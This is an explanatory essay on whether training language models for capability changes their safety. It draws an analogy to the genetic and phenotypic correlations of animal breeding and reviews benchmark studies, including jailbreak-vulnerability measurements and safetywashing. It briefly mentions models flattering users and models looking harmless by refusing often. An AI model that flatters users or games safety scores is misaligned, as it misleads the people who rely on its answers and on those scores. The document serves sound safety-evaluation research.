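# Capability and Safety Correlations Across AI Models and Within a Single Training Lineage

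## The question: will training a model for capability also change its safety?

Developers test language models for both capability and safety. Capability tests measure things like whether a model can solve maths problems or write working code, while safety tests measure things like whether it refuses to help a user commit fraud. Researchers who compare many models can ask whether the more capable ones are also safer. But a developer who is about to train one model to be more capable needs to know how that training will change that model's safety, which is a different question.

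Suppose a developer tests twenty models released by other companies and finds that the more capable ones refuse more harmful requests. The developer's own model ranks in the middle on both measures and is about to get several more weeks of training on maths and programming. If the model follows the same pattern as it becomes more capable, it will refuse more harmful requests without separate safety work. But if the developer counts on this and is wrong, it may skip that work and replace its model with a less safe one.

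The starting observation is realistic. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that operate a computer plan long tasks safely, reports that models that follow instructions better also tend to act more safely, most clearly among models whose weights are kept private. The paper tentatively attributes this to better instruction following, better reasoning and safety tuning, which is extra training that developers add on purpose. Several weeks of maths training would not include safety tuning.

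Breeders of animals and plants faced the same uncertainty. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) begins with Darwin's remark that a person who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". The paper applies this idea to language models, where training that rewards one thing can shift traits that the reward doesn't target.

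### How a language model is made

Inside a model, information passes through layers of connected nodes, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Training adjusts these weights. Two copies of a program with different weights are different models, so training a model further produces a new model by adjusting the old one's weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process of building a model into stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

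Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Many developers then use preference tuning, which adjusts the weights towards the better answer in each pair of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may reflect human preferences or be an automatic check, for instance of whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. An automatic check like this doesn't measure anything else about an answer, including whether it flatters the user.

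At any point the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints make models easier to study than animals in one respect, because the ancestor remains available. A researcher can test it alongside its descendants or train it in another direction.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole sequence of this kind. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. The larger version, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 chips. About 47 of those days went into the base model, which was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and question answering, and then trained to handle long documents. Post-training took the remaining nine or so.

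The team made several branches from the base model. Olmo 3 Think went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct went through the same kinds of training on different data and answers directly. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a smaller set of models, was trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model.

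The same account shows that the team made many choices during development. It built a suite of benchmarks to guide its decisions about the base model, evaluated candidates before settling on final checkpoints, and ran each post-training stage several times under different settings. These are all forms of selection, meaning any process that keeps or reinforces some variants over others. Selection happens among answers during reinforcement learning, among training runs inside a laboratory, and among released models when customers pick one company's over another's.

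### Capability traits and safety traits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The main comparison in *Olmo 3* scores the 32-billion-weight Think model and nine others on sixteen benchmarks, which cover competition maths, logic puzzles, programming, instruction following, general knowledge and chat. Each score is a capability trait, meaning a measured ability of the model. None of the sixteen benchmarks tests how a model responds to a harmful request.

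*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing phishing email and still decline to write one. A safety trait is a measured propensity that bears on harm, such as refusing harmful requests or not simply telling users what they want to hear.

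Dispositions vary by degree, so researchers usually measure them as rates. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) collected twenty responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past a model's refusals. A second model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the share of non-refusals was the model's vulnerability to that prompt. Because high vulnerability is bad and a high refusal rate is good, anyone comparing several safety scores first has to make them run in the same direction. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this by, for example, replacing the share of attacks that succeed with the share that fail. From here on, a higher score means a safer model.

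Capability and safety are easier to separate in their definitions than in benchmark scores. The AgentHarm benchmark gives an AI agent harmful tasks with several steps. Its safety score is one minus the average share of the grading criteria that the agent meets (Wang, Han and colleagues, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 2026). An agent that tries to commit fraud but meets none of the criteria therefore gets the same score as one that refuses. If further training made that agent more competent without changing its willingness to do harm, its safety score would fall. *LPS-Bench* addresses this problem by excluding failed runs, but the remaining runs may then be a different mix of tasks for each model.

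*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) places refusals in the lowest category of its harmfulness scale and warns that harm ratings need to be read alongside refusal rates, because a model can look harmless by refusing often. A change in a safety score after training therefore doesn't show on its own that the model's disposition has changed.

### What a correlation is

Two traits correlate positively when models that score high on one tend to score high on the other, and negatively when those models tend to score low on the other. A correlation coefficient measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no tendency. An example with four invented models shows how two common versions of the coefficient differ.

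| Model | Capability score | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 12 |
| C | 60 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 90 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. The calculation multiplies each model's differences from the average on the two traits, then adds up the products. For the models in the table, the total is 1,240. The largest total possible with this much spread in the scores is about 1,481, which would require the points to lie exactly on a rising line. Dividing the first total by the second gives a coefficient of 0.84. It is below 1 because the refusal rate barely changes from A to C and then jumps at D.

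Spearman's coefficient ignores the distances between scores. It replaces each score with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. The four models stand in the same order on both traits, so Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1. If B and C swapped refusal rates, it would drop to 0.8. Ren et al. and Wang et al. both use Spearman's coefficient to relate capability to safety, which makes sense because ten points on one benchmark need not mean the same as ten points on another.

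In *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*, a guide for medical researchers, Miot (2018) gives two warnings that matter here. A correlation does not show that one variable causes the other, and it does not carry over to a population or a range of values that nobody has studied. The developer with twenty test results has a coefficient for twenty finished products. Future checkpoints of the developer's own model are not among them and are a rather different population.

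### Unrelated models, siblings and lineages

The conclusions we can draw from comparing models depend on what those models have in common. This is easy to forget because a scatter plot looks the same whichever models it includes.

A cross-model correlation is a correlation over a set of separately released models, each counted once. Models from different developers may have little in common, because the developers chose different data, started from different random weights, had different budgets and held different views about what a model should refuse. In practice, such a set usually includes some related models. The set in *Safetywashing* includes two versions of Llama 3 from the same company, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion.

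Those two are siblings, meaning that they belong to the same model family, the set of models that a developer releases under one name. Siblings often share a data pipeline and a safety policy. Wang and colleagues computed a correlation over all 41 models in their larger panel, and a separate one within each of the six organisations that contributed at least four models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* compares older and newer releases under the names GPT, Claude, Pixtral and Qwen.

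Two models with the same name do not necessarily share weights, so comparing them may not show how further training changed a single model. The older Pixtral model in that study has 12 billion weights, and the newer one, Pixtral Large, is a bigger network, so it cannot be the older model after more training. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 releases in 17 families. They caution that their release sequences mix architectural branches with continued pretraining, and that a line joining two releases does not imply that one derives from the other. Outsiders often cannot find out whether one does. Even OLMo 3, among the best documented models in their sample, did not get the point that OLMo 2 had earned for disclosing the dependencies behind its base model.

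A lineage is a model together with the models trained further from its weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one. DeepSeek pretrained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained three models from it: the general assistant DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training R1 also produced three named intermediate checkpoints. A within-lineage correlation is any association between capability and safety within such a group, whether among successive checkpoints or among branches. It can also be measured within a single checkpoint, by sampling many answers and scoring each for both traits. Soubki and colleagues treat answers as members of a population in this way.

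Public repositories hold a great many lineages. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, by linking each model to the parent from which its maker derived it. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. (Laufer and colleagues use "sibling" for two models with the same parent. Those belong to one lineage, so they are closer relatives than siblings in the looser sense of a shared brand.)

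Recent studies compare checkpoints from the same training lineage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints descended from the same 7-billion-weight base. *Coopshift* (2026) tests three checkpoints from each of seven lineages: a base model, a fine-tuned model, and an aligned model, which has also been through preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Identifying a model's true parent still takes some care. InternLM2's developers released two pretrained models of the same size, one of which had received additional pretraining. The fine-tuned version came from the one without it, but this is documented only in the model card, the page that accompanies a release.

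Chang and colleagues designed their study to distinguish models that share weights from models that share only a training recipe. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed between runs on the same dataset. The seed is a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then put each of the 75 base models through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Two models from the same base belong to one lineage, and Chang and colleagues call them twins. Two models from separate runs on the same data belong to different lineages, even though their data, method and training budget are identical.

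The developer in the opening case has a cross-model correlation and wants to predict a change within a lineage. The correlation may still be useful, because released models are plentiful, cover a wide range of ability, and cost far less to test than new models cost to train, while a single lineage may offer only a handful of checkpoints that differ slightly. But released models also differ in whatever else their makers did, and much of this is held fixed within a lineage. Which consideration matters more is partly an empirical question, and it may depend on who is selecting what. A customer who switches suppliers also gets the new supplier's safety training, while a developer who rewards correct sums gets only the changes that come with getting sums right.

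The question is which of these comparisons, if any, we can use to predict how selection for capability will change safety, and for which kind of selection. Quantitative geneticists have worked out an answer to the corresponding question about livestock and crops. Their answer depends on separating the phenotypic correlation, which is the correlation between traits observed among individuals, from the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the parts of those traits that offspring inherit.

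## Phenotypic correlation, genetic correlation and the response to selection

A hen's weight depends partly on her genes and partly on other things, such as what she ate and whether she fell ill. She passes only the genes to her chicks. When a breeder keeps the heaviest hens, some are heavy because of their genes and others because they had the best feed, so only part of their advantage reaches the next generation.

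Quantitative geneticists, who study traits that many genes each affect a little, write this as P = A + E. P is the phenotype, the trait as measured on one animal. A is the additive genetic part, the sum of the average effects of all the gene variants the animal carries. E is the rest. Geneticists call it the environmental part, although it also includes measurement error and the effects of particular combinations of genes, which reproduction breaks up. If A and E vary independently, the variance of the phenotype is V_P = V_A + V_E.

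Heritability is the additive genetic share of phenotypic variance, h² = V_A / V_P, and it describes a trait in one population under one set of conditions. Czesak, Fox and Wolf (2006), in *Experimental Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, estimated it for egg length in a seed beetle that lays on more than one plant. They mated each of 127 males to about three females and measured the eggs that the daughters laid. Daughters of one father by different mothers share little except his genes, so the differences between fathers' families give an estimate of V_A. When the daughters laid on seeds of cat-claw acacia, V_A was 2.00 and V_E was 0.86 (in ten-thousandths of a square millimetre), giving a heritability of 0.70. On blue paloverde seeds, V_A was a little higher, at 2.49, but V_E was almost three times as large, at 2.48, and the heritability fell to 0.50.

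### Selection on one trait

The breeder's equation predicts how far a population moves when a breeder selects on one trait:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The response, R, is the average of their offspring minus that same population average. If the chosen hens average 200 grams heavier than the flock and the heritability of weight is 0.49, their chicks should grow up to average 98 grams heavier than the old flock. The other 102 grams came from the environmental part, which the chicks don't inherit.

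Breeders often measure S in units of the trait's standard deviation, σ_P, and call the result the selection intensity, i. Then S = iσ_P and R = ih²σ_P. An intensity of 1 corresponds to keeping roughly the best 40% as parents. The equation assumes that offspring live in the same conditions as their parents. It also assumes that only selection changes the inherited part between generations, which the more general Price equation does not require.

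Predictions for a single trait are fairly good but not exact. Czesak and colleagues selected their beetles for egg length over nine generations and re-estimated its heritability from the responses. On acacia, the estimates for the four selected lines ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, all lower than the 0.70 estimated from the family comparison.

### Splitting a correlation in two

Suppose the breeder also measures the number of eggs each hen lays. Call weight x and egg number y. Their phenotypic correlation across the flock, r_P, has two sources, because the same genes may affect both traits and so may the same environmental conditions. The genetic correlation, r_A, is the correlation between the additive genetic parts of x and y, and the environmental correlation, r_E, is that between their environmental parts.

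Covariances add up in the same way as variances, so the phenotypic covariance of x and y is the genetic covariance plus the environmental covariance. The genetic covariance equals r_A times the standard deviations of the two genetic parts. Since h² is the genetic share of the variance, its square root h is the genetic standard deviation divided by the phenotypic one, and the genetic standard deviation of x is h_xσ_Px. The environmental standard deviation is likewise e_xσ_Px, where e² = 1 − h². Dividing every term by σ_Pxσ_Py gives

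r_P = h_x h_y r_A + e_x e_y r_E

The phenotypic correlation r_P thus combines r_A and r_E. If both traits have the same heritability, the formula becomes a weighted average, h²r_A + (1 − h²)r_E, so when heritability is low, r_P mostly reflects shared conditions. A breeder who plots weight against egg number sees only r_P, and any given r_P is compatible with many pairs of r_A and r_E.

### What happens to the trait nobody selected

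If the breeder selects on weight alone, the resulting change in egg number is a correlated response. The standard formula, which Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, take from Douglas Falconer's textbook, is

CR_y = i h_x h_y r_A σ_Py

CR_y is the change in the average of y after one generation of selection on x, i is the intensity of that selection, and σ_Py is the phenotypic standard deviation of y.

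The environmental correlation is missing from this formula because conditions that affect both weight and egg number can make a heavy hen lay more eggs herself, but her chicks grow up in conditions of their own. The chicks' egg number depends on how much the chosen hens exceed the flock in the inherited part of egg number. That part rises with a hen's weight at a rate equal to the genetic covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, or r_A h_x h_y σ_Py / σ_Px. The chosen hens exceed the flock in weight by iσ_Px, and multiplying this by the rate gives the formula.

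In an invented flock, the square root of the heritability is 0.7 for weight and 0.5 for egg number, so the heritabilities are 0.49 and 0.25. Genes that make hens heavier tend to make them lay fewer eggs (genetic correlation r_A = −0.4). Better-fed hens are heavier and also lay more (environmental correlation r_E = +0.6). The breeder selects on weight with an intensity of 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
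|---|---|---|
| Genetic contribution to r_P | 0.7 × 0.5 × (−0.4) | −0.14 |
| Environmental contribution to r_P | 0.714 × 0.866 × 0.6 | +0.37 |
| Phenotypic correlation r_P | −0.14 + 0.37 | +0.23 |
| Change in egg number after one generation | 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × (−0.4) | −0.14 standard deviations |
| Prediction with r_P in place of r_A | 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23 | +0.08 standard deviations |

A breeder who relies on r_P gets the direction of the change in egg number wrong. Looking at the chosen hens would reinforce the mistake, because they lay 0.23 standard deviations more eggs than the flock average. Their daughters, however, lay fewer than the average. Selecting directly on egg number with the same intensity would raise it by 0.25 standard deviations, so selecting on weight loses more than half of a generation's possible progress.

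In this flock, any environmental correlation above about 0.23 would make r_P positive and hide the unfavourable genetic correlation. If both heritabilities were 0.81 and nothing else changed, r_P would be −0.21, and the breeder could see the unfavourable relationship in the plot. The sign reverses only when heritability is low or moderate and the environmental correlation has the opposite sign to the genetic correlation.

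### Many traits at once

Selection often acts on several traits together, and the breeder's equation then takes a matrix form, R = Gβ. R is now a list of responses, one for each trait. G is the table of additive genetic variances (on its diagonal) and covariances (everywhere else). β is a list of selection gradients, each of which measures how reproductive success changes with one trait while the other traits stay fixed. For two traits the equation reads

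R_x = V_Ax β_x + cov_A β_y

R_y = V_Ay β_y + cov_A β_x

where cov_A is the genetic covariance between x and y. *Genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection linkage and inbreeding* derives the matrix form on the assumption that the traits follow a multivariate normal distribution before selection in every generation, and it notes that researchers can estimate G from correlations between relatives.

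The gradients are β = P⁻¹S, where P is the table of phenotypic variances and covariances and S is the list of selection differentials. Multiplying by P⁻¹ removes the part of each differential that exists only because the traits are correlated in the parents. The invented hens had a differential of 0.23 standard deviations for egg number, but β_y = 0 because the breeder did not select on egg number. The response in egg number is then R_y = cov_A β_x, which is the correlated-response formula again.

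Darwin's finches show the difference in a wild population. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives measurements on 634 medium ground finches from 1976, of which only 15% survived to 1977. The survivors were heavier and had longer, deeper bills than the average bird before selection. The selection gradients were 0.48 for weight, 0.53 for bill depth and −0.14 for bill length, so among birds of equal weight and bill depth, a long bill was, if anything, a slight disadvantage. Average bill length still increased from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation, because it had genetic correlations of 0.95 with weight and 0.90 with bill depth.

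Two mechanisms produce genetic correlations. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both traits. In linkage disequilibrium, variants of different genes occur together in individuals more often than chance would produce, for example because the genes lie close together on a chromosome. Mating preferences can also cause linkage disequilibrium. If females that prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, their offspring tend to inherit genes for both, so selection for long tails also spreads the preference, even if the two traits share no genes. The mechanism matters for forecasts because genetic shuffling in each generation gradually breaks up linkage disequilibrium but leaves pleiotropy intact.

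### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known story of a correlated response is about silver foxes. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and selected on behaviour alone, breeding those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. According to *Human Social Evolution*, he kept about the tamest 10% of each generation, which is a selection intensity of about 1.75 if tameness is normally distributed. As the story is usually told, within ten generations some foxes craved human attention and the population had also acquired floppy ears, turned-up tails, patches of white fur and a changed breeding season. Belyaev proposed that this selection had altered the regulation of several interconnected systems in the body, and later researchers suggested pleiotropic genes acting on the embryonic cells from which many of these features develop.

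*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputed much of this account. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that farmers in eastern Canada had bred since the late 1800s, selecting for both coat and behaviour. In 1928 a Canadian promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. An analysis of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, found only Canadian types in 24 foxes from the experiment. White patches, ears that stay floppy for longer than usual and changes in the breeding season had all appeared on the Canadian farms, so selection for tameness in Russia did not create them.

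That alone doesn't refute a correlated response. The breeder's equation describes selection on existing variation, and a rare trait can become common because it is genetically correlated with tameness. The frequencies are a better test. Curled tails occurred in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and white patches in 12% and 1%. Delayed ear raising differed little, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Skull measurements did not distinguish the selected foxes, although people often describe them as having shorter faces. A longer breeding season occurred in 16% of the selected population, but no pups from the out-of-season matings survived.

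The differences in tails and coats could reflect a genetic correlation with tameness, but Lord and colleagues point out that they could also come from genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. Both fox populations descend from few founders, and drift can be large in a small population. Lord and colleagues also found no data on whether tamer foxes within the selected population were more likely to have the other traits. Even if they were, this would only show a phenotypic correlation. To estimate the genetic correlation, a researcher would have to compare relatives, for instance by checking whether the siblings of very tame foxes have more white fur.

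The standard safeguard against drift is to repeat the selection in separate lines. The LibreTexts chapter describes such an experiment, in which Gerald Wilkinson selected male stalk-eyed flies for ten generations on the ratio of eye-stalk length to body length. He selected upwards in two populations and downwards in two more, and kept two as controls. Males ended with a ratio of 1.29 in the upward lines and 1.14 in the downward lines. Females, which Wilkinson had not selected, ended at 0.90 and 0.82. Drift would be unlikely to move four separate lines in the directions that a genetic correlation between the sexes predicts.

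*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published comment, accepts that the critics raise valid points about the origins of the fox experiment but rejects their broader conclusion, arguing that their criteria exclude features that are nearly universal among domestic animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many comparisons behind those features use unsuitable "wild" populations, such as Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses. They argue for defining the syndrome as the set of traits that become more common because of domestication. By that definition, finding several traits together in domestic animals is only a first step towards showing that a syndrome exists.

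### Can the phenotypic correlation stand in for the genetic one?

Phenotypic correlations are easy to estimate by measuring two traits on a few hundred animals. Genetic correlations also require data on relatives or on DNA, and the estimates are noisy unless the sample is very large. In 1988 the biologist James Cheverud proposed that researchers who cannot measure genetic correlations precisely can often use phenotypic ones instead. Biologists call this Cheverud's conjecture.

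Given the decomposition, the conjecture can hold only if the heritabilities are high, which leaves little room for the environmental term, or if r_E is close to r_A. Cheverud argued for the second possibility. Genes and environmental conditions both affect the body through the same growth processes, so he expected them to change pairs of traits in similar ways. For example, a better diet and a gene that increases growth should each lengthen both legs.

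Cheverud tested the idea on 41 pairs of phenotypic and genetic correlation matrices from published studies. Across all the pairs, the match was loose, and the squared genetic correlations were on average much higher than the squared phenotypic ones. In the studies with an effective sample size of 40 or more, the squared genetic correlations were only slightly higher and the patterns were very similar. He concluded that much of the mismatch came from noisy estimates of the genetic correlations.

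Willis, Coyne and Kirkpatrick (1991) objected in *Can One Predict the Evolution of Quantitative Characters Without Genetics?*, partly because most of Cheverud's data came from animals raised in laboratories. Uniform housing and food reduce V_E, and when V_E is small the phenotypic correlation has to be near the genetic one, even if the environment would separate them in nature. Willis and colleagues also gave later researchers a useful measure, the average absolute gap between r_P and r_A, which reveals large errors for individual pairs of traits that a high correlation between the two sets of values can hide.

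Later tests had mixed results, depending on the kind of trait. In 1996 Derek Roff found average gaps of between 0.24 and 0.46 in published data, which he thought sampling error could explain. Agreement was best for measurements of body form. In 1998 Waitt and Levin tested the conjecture on measurements of body form in plants, and their results supported Cheverud and Roff. They discussed plasticity, the direct effect of growing conditions on a trait, as a reason some kinds of trait might fit the conjecture less well than others. Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2007 that for some traits the effects of conditions oppose those of the genes, as in the invented flock, and that the conjecture probably does not hold for traits in general.

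Genetic correlations are harder to infer from phenotypic ones for behaviour than for body form. In 2011 Ned Dochtermann compared published phenotypic and genetic correlations between animal behaviours. The two sets correlated at 0.86 but differed by 0.27 on average. Dochtermann concluded that a phenotypic correlation between behaviours reliably indicates the direction of the genetic correlation but is a poor guide to its size.

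The largest of these tests was in humans. In *Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations*, Sodini, Kemper and colleagues (2018) randomly split 108,035 people of British or Irish ancestry from the UK Biobank, a large store of health and genetic data, into two halves. They studied ten measurements of body form, such as height and grip strength, and seven other traits, such as blood pressure, reaction time and neuroticism. They estimated genetic correlations from common DNA variants in unrelated people rather than from family data, and compared the genetic correlations in one half of the sample with the phenotypic correlations in the other. Across all 136 pairs of the 17 traits, the two sets correlated at about 0.97, with an average gap of 0.06 and a largest gap of 0.24.

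These people live in ordinary conditions, not in a laboratory, which answers part of the 1991 objection. Heritabilities were low, averaging 0.20, so r_P depended mostly on the environmental correlations. The close match therefore means that the environmental correlations resembled the genetic ones, and Sodini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 between the two sets.

The result has some limitations, however. Sodini and colleagues calculated the environmental correlations from r_P and r_A instead of measuring them separately. Their heritabilities count only common DNA variants, so some inherited effects of rarer variants end up in the part labelled environmental and could make it look more like the genetic part. Several of the traits are also closely related, including weight, body mass index, waist, hip circumference and the grip strength of each hand, and mixing near-duplicates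 with barely related traits easily produces a high overall correlation. Sodini and colleagues caution that their seven other traits may not represent the whole range. The average gap also rose to as much as 0.20 when they stopped adjusting for age, sex and similar differences between people.

Two newer human studies show the kinds of error that remain. *The Genetic Architecture of Biological Age in Nine Human Organ Systems* compares the apparent ages of people's organs, relative to their actual age, and reports support for the conjecture. The genetic correlation was 0.40 and the phenotypic one 0.38 for muscle and liver, but 0.35 and 0.19 for muscle and lungs, where a forecast based on the phenotypic correlation would be only about half the right size. *Korea4K*, a study of 4,157 Korean genomes, found that genetic and phenotypic correlations mostly had the same sign, with two exceptions. One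 was waist size and creatinine, a waste product used to check kidney function, and a database built on UK Biobank data shows the same reversal.

In the invented flock, r_P and r_A differed by 0.63, more than twice the largest gap in the UK Biobank test. Reversals that large seem uncommon among the traits that biologists have studied most. The conjecture gives a reasonable first guess, particularly about the direction of a correlation and about measurements of body form, but a breeder can't tell from r_P alone whether a particular pair of traits is an exception.

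### When the genetic correlation itself mispredicts

A breeder who has measured r_A correctly can still get a wrong forecast. According to the formula, selecting on x by one standard deviation should change y by as many standard deviations as the same selection on y would change x. Selecting downwards should have the same effect as selecting upwards, with the sign reversed. Experimental results often differ from these predictions, and Bohren and colleagues collected several cases.

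In one of them, Falconer selected mice for fast growth on a rich diet and, separately, on a poor diet, and each time measured how the mice grew on the other diet. Treating growth on each diet as a separate trait, he could calculate the realized genetic correlation, the value of r_A that would make the formula fit the responses he saw. Over the first four generations the two selection programmes gave 0.67 and 0.65, which agree closely. Over generations five to thirteen they gave 1.25 and −0.02. No real correlation can exceed 1, so the quantities Falconer had measured at the start no longer described his mice. In a different experiment, selecting fruit flies for more bristles on one part of the body also raised the number on another part, while selecting for fewer left it unchanged. But the formula sometimes works well. In fruit flies that Reeve and Robertson selected for wing or thorax length,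 the realized genetic correlations agreed with the original estimate.

Bohren and colleagues used a simple computer model to find out how such asymmetry arises. In one version, two genes affect both traits. A variant of the first gene raises x by two units and y by one. A variant of the second raises x by one unit and lowers y by two. When each variant makes up half the copies of its gene in the population, the two genes' contributions to the genetic covariance cancel, so the formula predicts no correlated response.

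Selection on x favours the first gene's variant most strongly, because it adds two units of x. Nearly every animal soon carries that variant, so it no longer makes any difference between animals. The second gene still varies, and further selection on x spreads the variant that lowers y. Selection on y uses up the variation in the second gene first, leaving variation in the first gene, which raises both traits. After nine generations the realized genetic correlation was about −0.25 under selection on x and about +0.25 under selection on y, though both programmes had started from identical populations.

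The model has very few genes, and the asymmetry takes longer to appear when there are more. Bohren and colleagues still concluded that it should be common, since only a few special combinations of gene effects and frequencies avoid it. They expected selection to change a genetic covariance faster than the variances, because positive and negative contributions to the covariance partly cancel and a small shift in either can alter the balance. Forecasts of correlated responses should therefore become inaccurate sooner than forecasts for the selected trait.

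Czesak and colleagues examined the role of the environment in seed beetles by treating egg length on acacia and egg length on paloverde as two traits. From family data, they estimated a genetic correlation of 0.99 between the two. They then selected for larger or smaller eggs on one plant for nine generations, keeping the top or bottom 20% of females each time, and measured the eggs on both plants. Each treatment had two replicate lines.

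| Plant used for selection | Realized r_A, larger eggs | Realized r_A, smaller eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Cat-claw acacia | 0.45 and 0.39 | 0.91 and 0.71 |
| Blue paloverde | 0.75 and 0.97 | 0.77 and 0.71 |

All responses went in the predicted direction, but selection for larger eggs on acacia increased egg size on paloverde less than half as much as the estimate implied. The result was similar across replicates, so drift is an unlikely explanation. The researchers reproduced the pattern with a model in which some genes affect egg size on both plants and others only on paloverde. If the shared variants for large eggs were already common at the start, selection for larger eggs on acacia would soon use up the shared variation. The variation specific to paloverde would remain, so the genetic correlation would fall.

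With many traits, the same problem applies to G. The equation R = Gβ is accurate enough for one generation, but a forecast over dozens of generations needs G to stay roughly constant. Selection, drift, new mutations and the reshuffling of genes all change G, by amounts that depend on genetic details researchers rarely know. Theory therefore does not settle how stable G is, so biologists have had to compare estimates from different populations.

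Some of those comparisons are encouraging. Royauté, Hedrick and Dochtermann (2020), in *Behavioral syndromes shape evolutionary trajectories via conserved genetic architecture*, measured the behaviour of field crickets from several populations and bred them to estimate the genetic covariances. The populations shared a conserved pattern of covariance between behaviours, and their average behaviours had diverged within the limits of that pattern, as one would expect if G had stayed stable long enough to shape their evolution. Pigliucci, in *Genetic variance–covariance matrices*, argues on conceptual and empirical grounds that studies of G cannot reveal the constraints on natural selection. In the computer model of Bohren and colleagues, a covariance of zero concealed two genes with strong and opposite effects, which illustrates one difficulty with using G that way.

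Bohren and colleagues advised breeders to re-estimate the genetic quantities in each generation. They thought accurate prediction over longer periods would require knowing which genes contribute to a genetic covariance, as well as its size.

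## Correlation across released models

Cross-model correlations, like phenotypic ones, are easy to measure. Ren and colleagues measured many of them in 2024, and later researchers have built on their work.

Ren and colleagues measured how closely a wide range of safety benchmarks follow capability across released models. They were concerned about safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as safety progress.

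### How the capabilities score works

The analysis used twelve capability benchmarks covering common-sense reasoning, maths, medical exam questions, general knowledge and similar skills. It put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the result.

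Next they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the columns vary most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. These weights are the first principal component, and a model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. An invented example with two benchmarks shows the arithmetic.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Maths, standardised | Coding, standardised | Capabilities score |
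|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | 10 | −1.34 | −1.07 | −1.70 |
| X | 50 | 30 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Y | 60 | 20 | 0.45 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| Z | 70 | 60 | 1.34 | 1.60 | 2.08 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are always 0.707, so model W scores 0.707 × (−1.34) + 0.707 × (−1.07) = −1.70. The capabilities score captures 92% of the variance in the two standardised columns. The other 8% comes from differences between a model's two standardised scores, such as when X codes better than Y but is weaker at maths.

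The share of variance on the first component depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, it would be about one twelfth, or 8%. If every pair correlated at 0.675, it would be (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%. Among the study's 26 chat models, which had been through post-training, the capability benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.675, and the first component captured 70.8% of the variance. Among the 27 base models, it captured 78.3%. A large first component therefore means that the benchmarks rise and fall together, but it doesn't explain why.

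Finally, Ren and colleagues computed Spearman's coefficient between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. They repeated this with training compute in place of the capabilities score for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it.

### The results in 2024

Ren and colleagues report their correlation coefficients as percentages, such as 78.7% for MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The table gives some of their results as decimals.

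| Safety trait | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that users prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.642 |
| Giving answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | – |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable | ETHICS | 0.822 | 0.703 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 | 0.697 |
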